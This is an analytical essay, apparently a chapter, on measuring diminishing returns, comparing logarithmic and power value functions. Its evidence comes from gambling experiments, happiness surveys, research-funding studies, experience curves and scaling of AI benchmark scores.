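The direction of some predicted effects depends on σ. If a public good becomes 10 per cent cheaper to provide, people provide more of it under every isoelastic form. But their total spending on it rises by 11 per cent under the square root, stays the same under the logarithm, and falls by 5 per cent when σ is 2.

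## What do people's choices and reported wellbeing show?

Since σ can change even the direction of a prediction, a modeller needs evidence about its size. If v measures output, that evidence has to come from the project itself. To estimate σ for the value of money to people, researchers have studied choices between gambles and surveys that ask people how happy they are.

### Raising the stakes

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz described an informal survey about gambles. Respondents preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 over a sure 10 cents, but they preferred a sure $1 million over a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. The two choices differ only in the size of the stakes.

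In prospect theory, a chance p of winning x has the value w(p)·v(x), where w(p) is the weight that a person gives to the probability. A person therefore takes the one-in-ten gamble over a tenth of the prize when

w(0.1) > v(x)/v(10x).

With a power function, the right-hand side is 10^(−β) whatever the stakes, because one per cent more money always adds about β per cent to value. Someone who gambles for $1 must therefore also gamble for $10 million. Here β is the elasticity of value, a·v'(a)/v(a), which is different from σ.

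By contrast, the elasticity of the offset logarithm θ·ln(1 + a/c) falls as the amount grows, from almost 1 far below c to 0.72 at c and 0.38 at 10c. The ratio v(x)/v(10x) therefore rises with the stakes, from about 0.10 when x is tiny to 0.29 at c and 0.52 at 10c. If a person treats a 10 per cent chance of 10x as though it were 19 per cent, they gamble until the sure amount x reaches roughly 0.3c and take the sure amount above that, as Markowitz's respondents did.

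Scholten and Read make this argument in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, where they also review earlier experiments. In those experiments, people became more cautious about gains as the stakes rose, at low, medium and high probabilities, but the results for losses were mixed. In Scholten and Read's own studies, most people followed Markowitz's pattern for gains, but the same people split into five groups for losses, including one that was cautious at all stakes and another that took risks at all stakes. The evidence for a falling elasticity of value therefore comes from gains.

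### An exponent of 0.88

The best-known estimate of a power function comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They paid 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford $25 each to compare gambles with a series of sure amounts. From these choices they worked out the sure amount that each student found as good as each gamble. They fitted a power function and a probability weighting function to each student's answers. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, so σ was only 0.12.

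Tversky and Kahneman chose a power function because the cash sums that students valued as much as a gamble rose roughly in proportion to the prizes. The median student valued an even chance of $50 at $21 and an even chance of $200 at $76, about 3.6 times as much for a prize four times as large. For a 10 per cent chance of the same prizes, the figures were $9 and $20, a ratio of only about 2.2. Tversky and Kahneman noted that for gains the cash sums tended to grow more slowly than the stakes, but they judged the departures from proportionality slight.

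The prizes in the study went no higher than $400, and over that range assuming a constant exponent may cause little error. Outside that range, some of the fitted model's predictions are odd. With the median estimates, a 10 per cent chance of $10 million is worth about $1.5 million, so the model predicts that a typical person would choose that gamble over a certain $1 million.

### How the rest of the model changes the exponent

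An exponent from a gambling experiment depends on the probability weights that the researcher fits alongside it. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued an even chance of $100 at $36. Any combination of weight and exponent with w(0.5) = 0.36^β reproduces that answer exactly:

| Weight on a 50 per cent chance | Exponent β | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
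| 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the last row, the value of money doesn't diminish, and the student's caution comes entirely from pessimism about the odds. A researcher can separate the two explanations only by asking about several prizes and probabilities, and even then different combinations of the two tend to fit the answers about equally well. The problem is worse when a study takes some parameter values from earlier work instead of estimating them. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, observe that much of the literature does this or estimates only some of the theory's parameters.

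This may partly explain why published exponents vary so much. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) lists estimates for gains from 0.21 to 0.89, and Stott's own median was 0.19. Including that median, σ ranges from 0.11 to 0.81. A 10 per cent rise in a firm's reward would increase its investment by 138 per cent if its value function had a σ of 0.11, and by 12 per cent if σ were 0.81.

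Stott's main aim was to compare functional forms. At the University of Warwick, 96 people each made 90 choices between pairs of gambles, with prizes of up to £40,000. Stott played out one of each person's choices at a much smaller scale, paying at most £5. The models combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four choice rules, making 256 in all. The models need a choice rule because people are inconsistent. In the studies Stott reviews, 12 to 33 per cent of choices changed when the same question was repeated.

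Stott fitted 256 models to each person's choices and ranked them by a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Averaged over all the weighting functions and choice rules, the power and logarithmic value functions ranked almost equally, with mean ranks of 96.2 and 97.8. The linear function did much worse, with a mean rank of 191.3. Stott's logarithmic function was ln(a + x), where a is a free constant, so the scale at which it curved could be fitted to each person.

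Which of the two did better depended on the choice rule. Two of the rules are the ones that appeared earlier as models of contests. Under the logit rule, the chance of choosing a gamble depends on the difference between the two gambles' values, while under a rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce it depends on their ratio. The mean ranks below are for models with the same one-parameter weighting function, and lower is better:

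| Choice rule | Power | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in values (logit) | 48.9 | 56.7 |
| Ratio of values (Luce) | 55.1 | 53.3 |

The power function with the logit rule was the best of the 256 models. It did significantly better than the logarithm with the same rule, but not than the logarithm with Luce's rule. The choice rule matters because the logit rule depends on differences between values, while Luce's rule depends on their ratios. Adding a constant to every value changes the ratios but not the differences, so under Luce's rule choices depend on the level of the value function as well as its curvature. The result of comparing value functions under only one choice rule therefore depends partly on that rule.

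### From £10 to £100,000

Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, varied the stakes more deliberately and favoured the logarithm. Their first experiment used answers from 45 economics students at the University of Reading, with prizes from £10 to £200 and probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They paid two randomly chosen students according to one of their choices. At even odds, the students took risks for the smallest prize, were roughly neutral at intermediate prizes and avoided risk at £200. The second used 41 students and hypothetical prizes from £200 to £100,000, and included losses.

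Bouchouicha and Vieider fitted several value functions with the same flexible weighting function. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood over a model in which value is proportional to money. An improvement of 1 means the fitted model makes the observed answers about 2.7 times as likely.

| Value function | Prizes up to £200, real | Prizes up to £100,000, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Offset logarithm | 28.4 | 15.8 |
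| Exponential | 23.6 | 14.1 |
| Power | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The power function did no better than a straight line in either experiment, despite having an extra parameter. It failed because its σ is constant, so it cannot represent caution that grows with the stakes.

The evidence for the logarithm in particular is weaker. The exponential function, (1 − e^(−μx))/μ, fits nearly as well, even though it has a ceiling and its σ, which equals μx, rises without limit. The logarithm has neither property. Its lead is statistically significant in both experiments, but most of the improvement comes from letting σ rise with the stakes, which both functions do. A pure logarithm, with σ fixed at 1, would not have produced this improvement.

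A wrong value function can also distort the rest of the model. When Bouchouicha and Vieider used the power form, the fitted probability weights were lower for large prizes than for small ones, although in prospect theory the weights are supposed to depend only on the odds. When they used the logarithm, this effect disappeared in the first experiment. In the second, whether it disappeared depended on where they drew the line between low and high stakes. For losses, they found no clear effect of stakes, and the fitted value function was nearly straight.

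Converting the two experiments' estimates into a common unit reveals a further difficulty with the logarithm. The amount at which marginal value has fallen by half, c, is about £62 in the first experiment and about £82,000 in the second. The statistical uncertainty is large, but it does not come close to explaining a difference of more than a thousandfold. The experiments used different students, and the second group's prizes were imaginary, so several explanations are possible. One is that people judge a prize against the other prizes on offer. At £200, the highest prize in one experiment and the lowest in the other, the first group avoided an even gamble while the second was about neutral.

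Whatever the cause, a modeller cannot take c from one setting and use it in another. Under the first experiment's estimates, a 10 per cent chance of £10 million is worth about £3,000, which is as implausibly low as Tversky and Kahneman's $1.5 million for a similar gamble is high. An offset of £62 is also much too small to be a person's wealth, so the fitted curve is not Bernoulli's utility function, though it has the same formula. A person with £25,000 and Bernoulli's utility would value an even chance of £200 at £99.80.

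### Income and happiness

Small gambles are therefore weak evidence of how the value of income changes between poverty and wealth. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) instead uses people's reports of how happy or satisfied they were. Estimates of σ from choices under uncertainty range from 0 to 10 or more, and such choices depend on forecasts of happiness, which are often wrong.

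Layard and colleagues drew on six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 observations of people aged 30 to 55. In two of the surveys, from Germany and Britain, the same people answered year after year. Layard and colleagues converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and assumed that happiness is an isoelastic function of income plus terms for age, sex, education, marriage and work. They added a term for each country and survey year, because Danes, for example, might describe the same level of wellbeing more cheerfully than Poles. They then estimated the best-fitting σ.

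The six estimates lay between 1.19 and 1.34, close together given how different the surveys were, and the combined estimate was 1.26. All six are above 1, so among isoelastic functions the data support a curve that bends slightly more than the logarithm and count against any positive power. Under the logarithm, going from £200,000 to £400,000 adds as much happiness as going from £20,000 to £40,000. With a σ of 1.26, it adds 55 per cent as much.

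The result leaves out the 5 per cent of people whose incomes were furthest above what their circumstances would predict, and the 5 per cent furthest below. Layard and colleagues dropped them because they judged that many of these figures were wrong or temporary. Happiness had no clear relationship with income among the people they dropped.

### What a straight line against log income shows

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used more than a million reports from Americans of how they felt at the time. Average wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 a year as below it. If σ were 1.26, the slope would fall by about 30 per cent with each fourfold rise in income, and the line would visibly bend.

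A straight line of this kind means that equal percentage differences in income go with equal differences in the average score, so each extra dollar goes with a smaller difference at higher incomes. The average score differs as much between people on $20,000 and $40,000 as between people on $200,000 and $400,000. The line alone doesn't show that money causes happiness, because it compares different people, and cheerful people may earn more.

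Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that emotional wellbeing stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the newer data in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) and confirmed the flattening, but only among the least happy 20 per cent. They concluded that the older measure had a ceiling, so it could not distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already fairly happy.

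According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, happiness in the least happy group rises with income up to about $100,000 and then levels off. For people in the middle of the happiness range, the line is straight, and for the happiest group it gets steeper above $100,000. The overall line is straight partly because these opposite bends cancel out, much as exponential learning curves can average out to a power law.

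For the separate curves, the researchers calculated each percentile of happiness within each income category, according to a figure caption reproduced by the South Seattle Emerald's *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). The unhappy people on $50,000 and the unhappy people on $300,000 are therefore different people, so the curve for unhappy people does not show that an unhappy person would gain nothing from a rise in income above $100,000.

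### Does the scale have equal steps?

All these estimates treat the step from 4 to 5 on an answer scale as the same amount of wellbeing as the step from 8 to 9. Suppose reported happiness rises by one point with every doubling of income. Then σ is 1 if each point stands for the same amount of wellbeing, but 0.5 if each point stands for 1.41 times as much as the one below it, because wellbeing then grows as the square root of income. The survey answers are identical in both cases. Stevens's experiments on sensation had the same problem.

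Layard and colleagues defend such scales by pointing out that people's answers correlate with their friends' ratings of them, measurements of brain activity, and later behaviour such as leaving a job or a marriage. This is good evidence that people with higher scores tend to be happier. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the steps between scores, because stretching the top of the scale would leave everyone in the same order and might hardly change the correlations.

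A direct check for unequal steps on the wellbeing scale found some sign that the upper steps stand for more wellbeing than the lower ones, but correcting for this reduced σ only from 1.26 to 1.24. For σ to be as low as 0.5, over four doublings of income, from £10,000 to £160,000, the last point on the scale would have to represent 2.8 times as much wellbeing as the first. That seems a lot, though nobody can rule it out by observing how much wellbeing each point represents to another person. A σ near 1 looks like a reasonable reading of the surveys, but they cannot establish whether it is exactly 1.

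### Weighing gains to rich and poor

Governments need a number anyway if they want to compare gains to people with different incomes. With an isoelastic function, a small gain to someone with income y counts for

(average income / y)^σ

times as much as the same gain to someone on the average income. For a person with a tenth of the average, a pound counts for 10 pounds if σ is 1 and for 31.6 if σ is 1.5. The estimate of 1.26 from Layard and colleagues gives 18.2. A scheme that costs people on average incomes £15 for every £1 that reaches the poorer person is therefore a bad one under the logarithm and a good one under either of the other values.

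The weights differ much less for people nearer the average income. For someone on half the average income, the weight is 2 if σ is 1 and 2.8 if σ is 1.5.

The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, used a σ of 1.3 for such weights, so a pound to someone on a tenth of the average income counted as much as £20 to someone on the average. It used a σ of 1 when discounting benefits to future people, who it assumed would be richer. In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, suggested 1.4, which gives the person on a tenth of the average a weight of 25. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn and the 2003 version, which sets no such figure, reinstated.

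These weights apply only to small gains. If a person on a tenth of the average income receives enough to double their income, the later pounds count for less because the person is already less poor. The average weight per pound is then 6.9 instead of 10 under the logarithm, and 18.5 instead of 31.6 when σ is 1.5.

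## What do measured returns to research, production and computing show?

When v measures output, researchers can compare spending with the papers published, goods made or tests passed. They have studied research grants especially closely because papers and citations are easy to count, though both are only rough measures of what research is worth.

### Comparing scientists, or one scientist in different years

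Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018), in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, followed 240 scientists at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. Public funding per scientist averaged $360,000 a year and ranged from about $10,000 to $2 million. The researchers fitted a power function, so the exponent is the percentage rise in output associated with a one per cent rise in funding.

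One estimate of the exponent pooled all the scientists, and so partly compared well-funded people with poorly funded ones. The other compared each scientist only with the same scientist in other years. The last row of the table is the sum of the first two rows, because multiplying two powers adds their exponents.

| Measure of output | Exponent, all scientists pooled | Exponent, same scientist in different years |
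|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Average impact factor of the journals | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Papers weighted by impact factor | 0.57 | 0.22 |

By the weighted measure, scientists with twice the money produce 48 per cent more, but doubling one scientist's money adds only 16 per cent. Much of the 48 per cent probably arises because successful scientists attract more funding. Suppose a funder is dividing a budget between two scientists, one of whom produces twice as much as the other from the same money. The best division is 5:1 in favour of the more productive scientist if the funder uses the pooled exponent, which comes from comparing different scientists, and 2.4:1 if the funder uses the exponent for changes in one scientist's money.

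The second comparison is still observational, and a scientist may win more money just when the work is going well. For individual grants, Mairesse and colleagues tried to correct for this by using only differences in grant size traceable to other influences, such as growth in national research budgets. The correction raised the exponent for papers per grant from 0.33 to 0.43.

They did not fit a logarithm, but they checked whether the power function was systematically wrong at any level of funding. In the same-scientist comparison, the only exception to a good fit was the group with more than $1.5 million a year, which published about 1.9 times as many papers, relative to the curve, as the group with the least money. That estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, it counts against the logarithm even more than against the power function. An offset logarithm with the same elasticity of value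 at $360,000 predicts 58 per cent more papers at $2 million than at $360,000, while the power function predicts 76 per cent more.

The paper also uses "diminishing returns" to mean a fall in total output, which its results reject at high levels of funding. Marginal returns clearly do diminish, since the exponent is 0.33.

How a funder divides the money can matter as much as the amount. In a simulation based on the estimates, a scientist with $500,000 a year publishes 2.9 papers with two equal grants and 4.5 with five. With an exponent of 0.33, a funder would have to almost quadruple the money to get the same increase. The extra papers appear in journals with a lower average impact factor, perhaps because scientists feel obliged to show at least one paper for every grant.

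### A cap on grants

In 2017 Michael Lauer and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) related the citations that scientists received to an index of the grants they held. They too fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both quantities, which amounts to fitting a power function. They found diminishing returns, and the NIH proposed to cap each scientist's grants and give the savings to scientists at earlier stages of their careers. After protests, it dropped the cap and instead set aside money for these earlier-career scientists.

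Mairesse and colleagues object that the NIH study compared different scientists without allowing for some being more productive than others. In their own data, however, such comparisons made returns appear to diminish more slowly. If the same is true at the NIH, a study that allowed for these differences would find that returns diminish faster.

That would not settle the case for a cap, which depends on whether the next dollar produces more in a small laboratory than in a large one. With an exponent of 0.33, the next dollar produces as much for a scientist with four times a colleague's funding as it does for the colleague if the better-funded scientist would be 2.5 times as productive with equal funding. The NIH therefore needed to know both the exponent and how closely funding followed productivity.

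*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 24 studies of funding and research performance, ten of which reported only simple correlations. Of the 19 that looked at grant size, 17 found that larger grants had negative effects, no clear effect, or returns that flattened or diminished above some threshold.

This count groups together very different curves. One study of NIH grants found that output fell once a laboratory had more than about $750,000 in funding, which neither a logarithm nor a power function can reproduce, because both always rise. Another compared two sets of heart, lung and blood grants, with median sizes of $1.03 million and $1.87 million, and found similar citation impact per million dollars, which taken at face value means constant returns. The thresholds also ranged widely, from about $750,000 to $4.5 million. Aagaard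 and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that ever larger grants pay off, but little help in choosing a formula.

Other studies measure the effect of winning a grant at all. Mairesse and colleagues cite one which found that an NIH grant raised the recipient's publications by 7 per cent over five years. The effect may be small because many unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. A single figure like this cannot show the shape of the curve, because a modeller can fit either form to it by adjusting k or θ.

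### Drugs and experience curves

In *Part 4*, the companion to the essay on fields with many problems, Cotton-Barratt (2015) offers four kinds of data in support of logarithmic returns: drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and past progress in research. The quality-of-life example raises the same issues as the surveys of income and happiness. The drug approvals and experience curves are worth testing against a power function.

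Suppose spending on drug research grows by the same percentage every year, so that each year adds the same proportion to the total spent so far. A logarithmic function then implies a constant number of new drugs per year, and a power function implies a growing number.

Scannell reports in an OECD essay that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The table shows the growth in spending that each form would require to produce that fall.

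| Returns to total spending | σ | Growth in spending needed for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 | 100 times |
| a^0.13 | 0.87 | 200 times |
| a^0.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 times |
| a^0.75 | 0.25 | 100 million times |

The last two rows are not credible for a single industry over 60 years. The first two are harder to tell apart, because they differ only in whether yearly approvals stayed level or doubled. The drug data therefore support Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic form over the powers that modellers usually choose, but not over a very low power.

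Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly, whereas both forms predict a continued fall. Scannell adds that each newer drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases, so the value of the research may not have risen with the number of approvals.

An experience curve describes how the cost of making something falls as producers gain experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. If the first unit costs 1 and X is the total made so far, the cost of the next unit is

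X^(−0.32).

This is a power function, so it may seem odd to cite it as evidence for a logarithm. The answer depends on how one measures progress:

| Measure of progress | Formula | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on each unit | 1 − X^(−0.32) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| Number of 20 per cent cost cuts | ln X / ln 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Units made per unit of money | X^0.32 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0.68 |

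Returns are logarithmic only if each successive 20 per cent cut in cost is equally valuable. For a customer who buys a fixed number of units, the value lies in the total saving, which can't exceed the original cost. If the customer spends a fixed budget instead, the value lies in the number of units bought, which grows as a power law.

Costs can follow an experience curve even when experience does not reduce them. If output doubles every two years, and costs fall by 20 per cent every two years because of advances elsewhere, the data follow Wright's curve exactly. But a firm that doubled its output in a month would not cut its costs by 20 per cent.

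### Growth rates and levels

The same choice of measure underlies a dispute about whether research is becoming less productive. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Clancy's review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the disagreement with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Since yields rose from about 100 bushels to nearly 150, annual growth slowed from 1.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

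Each year of research added the same number of bushels, so returns to the accumulated research were constant when measured in bushels but diminishing when measured in percentages. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because, in standard models of economic growth, income grows by a constant percentage only if technology improves by a constant percentage.

Computer chips show a larger contrast. According to Clancy, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind this grew nearly twentyfold. That makes 25 doublings of transistors for about 4.3 doublings of research, or 5.8 for each one. If research grew at a steady rate throughout, accumulated research grew in the same proportion as yearly effort, and the number of transistors was proportional to

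(accumulated research)^5.8.

With an exponent this far above 1, returns *increase* steeply. Yet the number of doublings is a logarithm of accumulated research, and each doubling now takes almost twenty times as much research as it did at the start. Returns are logarithmic for a firm whose customers would pay the same for every doubling, but would follow the steep power law for a firm that could sell each transistor at a fixed price.

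Progress on one technology may also slow while researchers move to new ones. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at broader measures too, including years of life saved by medicine and the sales of individual firms. They again found that a constant percentage improvement took more and more research.

The result also depends on how one measures research. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by scientists' wages to get the number of scientists the money could have hired. In a 2018 discussion of their figures, the blog Slate Star Codex notes that research effort on crops rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on which research is included. For the same crop yields, the 6-fold figure implies an exponent about 1.8 times as large as the 24-fold figure does.

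### From computing to test scores

AI developers can vary the input over a far wider range. A language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power of the data and computing used to train it. Its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, often follows a different curve.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing reduces the error by 10 per cent, and that a model answers a question correctly once its error is below some threshold. A few questions are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between. The score might then rise like this:

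| Computing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Score | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

From 100 to 10,000 units, each tenfold increase adds 25 points to the score, which looks exactly logarithmic. A forecaster who saw only those three scores would predict 100 per cent at 100,000 units and an impossible 125 per cent at a million. The error keeps falling by the same proportion throughout, but fewer and fewer unsolved questions remain on the test.

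The scores in this example follow a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the input:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here S_max is the highest attainable score and t_mid is the input that achieves half of it. Differentiating twice shows that

σ = 1 − β + 2β·S/S_max.

The curve therefore starts like the power function t^β, has a σ of 1, like the logarithm, when the score is half its maximum, and approaches a σ of 1 + β as the score nears its ceiling. Researchers studying different parts of the same curve could reasonably report a power, a logarithm or a bounded function.

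*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) found this shape with working time as the input, rather than computing used in training. Five AI models each worked for 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. The models received feedback along the way, and the researchers recorded each model's best score so far on each task.

The log-sigmoid's typical error, averaged over all the tasks, was 0.39 points out of 100, compared with 0.72 for a plain logarithm. The log-sigmoid has some advantage because it has three adjustable constants and the logarithm has two. Three other S-shaped curves with three constants had errors of about 0.40, so the evidence that scores level off is much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

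*EdgeBench* does not test a power function, but its published averages allow a rough comparison between one and a logarithm. For each model, the table shows the 12-hour scores given by a logarithm and a power function that both pass through the model's scores at 2 and 6 hours.

| Model | Forecast from logarithm | Forecast from power | Actual score at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 51.3 |
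| GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 |

The logarithm's forecast is closer for every model and almost exact for GLM-5.1. For the other four models, both forecasts are too high. *EdgeBench* fitted log-sigmoids to the first 6.5 hours, and their typical error over the remaining hours was below 1 point for all five models.

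The logarithm and the power law differ by only about a point here because the forecast just doubles the time. At 72 hours, the same curves for Claude Opus 4.8 give 69 and 77, respectively.

The σ of a benchmark score can differ from the σ of a firm's revenue from using AI. The score's ceiling depends partly on the test, so an agent that has solved every task can still become more useful at work the test leaves out. An agent that raises its score from 40 to 50 may also add no value for a customer who needs the whole task done.

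The smooth curves are also averages over many tasks. On one task, an agent had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, of which only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. A firm with a single project is more likely to face uneven progress like this than a smooth logarithmic or power-law curve.

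## When can data tell the two forms apart?

The logarithm and the power function gave nearly the same forecasts for the AI models at 12 hours, but for Claude Opus 4.8 they were eight points apart at 72. The same thing can happen whenever the data cover a narrow range of inputs. Suppose that a project's value really follows a^0.2, but a researcher has seen only investments between 1 and 10 units. Value rises from 1 to 1.58 over that range, and the logarithm that passes through both end points is

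v(a) = 1 + 0.254·ln a.

| Investment | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, a^0.2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 2.51 | 3.98 |
| Logarithm | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 2.17 | 2.75 |

Between the end points, the logarithm is at most 0.034 too high, which is about 6 per cent of the total rise. Most measurements would be too noisy to reveal this gap. But at 1,000 units, the logarithm is 31 per cent too low.

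### How many measurements it takes

On a graph with ln a on the horizontal axis, a logarithm is a straight line and a^0.2 bends upwards. To tell the forms apart, the researcher has to detect this bend. If d is the typical distance between the true curve and the best-fitting straight line, and s is the standard deviation of the random error in each measurement, the number of measurements needed is roughly

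n = 7.85·(s/d)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bend at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table assumes that s is 0.2, about a third of the total rise between 1 and 10 units, and that the investments are spread evenly over ln a. The last column compares A + B·ln a with A + B·a^0.2, each with its best-fitting A and B.

| Range of investments | Typical miss of the best logarithm | Measurements needed | Chance that the logarithm fits 100 measurements better |
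|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.010 | 3,100 | 40% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.051 | 120 | 10% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.148 | 15 | 0.01% |

With 100 measurements between 1 and 10 units, the form that fits better is the correct one only slightly more often than chance. Halving the random error would cut the number of measurements needed to a quarter. Extending the range to 100 units instead would cut it to about 1/26 of the original number, so data from a few large projects can distinguish the forms better than data from many small ones.

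The researcher can also reduce the number of measurements needed from 3,100 to 1,100 by making half of them at about 3.2 units, where the bend is most visible, and a quarter at each end. However, many different curves with three adjustable constants can pass through three points, so the researcher could show that the logarithm is wrong but would learn little about which curve is right. Similarly, Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) note in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data* that any reasonable function fits very well when a forgetting experiment tests people's memory at only three or four delays.

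With enough data, the researcher would probably reject both forms, because no simple formula describes a real project exactly. Lindsay and Liu (2010) therefore assume that the model is false and ask how the chance of detecting this depends on sample size. By this standard, the logarithm is a poor approximation to a^0.2 between 1 and 1,000 but an excellent one between 1 and 10, where a test with a thousand measurements would usually not reject it.

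### When one form imitates the other

Model mimicry is the ability of one form to fit data that another produced. An extra constant can make it much worse. If the researcher adds an offset to the logarithm, one curve that fits the same project is

v(a) = 1 + 0.323·ln((a + 0.76)/1.76).

Between 1 and 10 units, this curve is off by at most 0.7 per cent of the total rise, an error that would take roughly 140,000 measurements to detect. But the offset raises the forecast for 1,000 units only from 2.75 to 3.05, still far below the true value of 3.98. The offset mostly changes the curve at small investments, so it can remove almost all the error between 1 and 10 units without correcting the forecast.

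Psychologists have long faced this problem. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the strength of a sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus. His argument resembled Bernoulli's. The smallest noticeable increase in a weight or in the brightness of a light is roughly a constant fraction of the starting level, and Fechner counted each such increase as an equal step in sensation. A century later, Stevens proposed replacing Fechner's law with a power function.

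Fechner's law gives the sensation produced by a stimulus of intensity x as k·ln(x + s), and Stevens's law gives it as c·x^b. Each has two constants, but Vandekerckhove, Matzke and Wagenmakers (2014) point out in *Model Comparison and the Principle of Parsimony* that Stevens's law is more flexible. Fechner's curve always flattens as the stimulus grows, whereas Stevens's flattens if b is below 1 and steepens if b is above 1. With c = 0.1 and b = 2, for example, Stevens's law gives sensations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 for intensities of 1, 2 and 3, which Fechner's law cannot fit. A close fit is therefore more impressive for Fechner's law, because it can fit fewer patterns of data.

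This advantage disappears in a model of investment that requires diminishing returns, because the modeller then allows only exponents below 1. A form's flexibility depends on both its formula and the limits the modeller places on its constants.

The estimated exponent can also depend on the experiment. Bernasconi and Seri note in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* that it often changes with the range and location of the stimuli and with how researchers average the answers. They link these effects to a theory of judgement by Luce and Narens. The exponent would also change with the range if the true function were not a power function. For example, if value is ln(1+a), a power function fitted through the end points of each range has an exponent of 0.54 between 1 and 10 units, 0.28 between 10 and 100, and 0.18 between 100 and 1,000. An exponent that keeps falling as projects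 get larger is therefore a reason to suspect a logarithm or a function with an upper limit.

Researchers can check for mimicry before they collect any data. Navarro and colleagues use a method they call landscaping. They generate many artificial data sets from one model, using the inputs and sample size of a planned or past experiment, and fit both models to each. They then do the same with data from the other model. If each model usually fits the data it generated much better than the other model does, the experiment can distinguish them. If the two fit about equally well whichever model produced the data, a real result from that experiment would be weak evidence for either model.

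Many real experiments do badly on checks of this kind. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* calculates that the approach many studies take has a poor chance of distinguishing rival accounts of how people combine information from different senses. Researchers in that field often just compared their results by eye with their preferred model's predictions. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* describes using a computer to choose experiments for which the models' predictions differ as much as possible. For a logarithm and a power function, this computer search is usually unnecessary, and experimenters can measure some much larger investments instead.

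### Penalties for flexibility

A form with more constants can fit better just by following the noise. The two most common corrections are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2·ln L + 2p

BIC = −2·ln L + p·ln n.

L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting constants, p is the number of constants and n is the number of observations. A lower score is better. The penalty for each constant is larger in BIC than in AIC when there are at least 8 observations.

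Navarro and colleagues fitted four models of forgetting to 72 data sets from earlier studies. The table shows the average ln L for each model. The AIC and BIC values are calculated from these averages, assuming 200 observations per data set for BIC.

| Model of forgetting | Constants | Average ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | −60 | 124 | 131 |
| Hyperbolic (odds of remembering fall as a power of time) | 2 | −38 | 80 | 87 |
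| Exponential of a power of time | 3 | −36 | 78 | 88 |
| Sum of two exponentials and a constant | 5 | −31 | 72 | 88 |

The exponential model does badly on both AIC and BIC. Of the other three models, the sum of exponentials does best on AIC, but the three are almost level on BIC, with the hyperbolic model slightly ahead. Navarro and colleagues found no undisputed winner, even after fitting many data sets.

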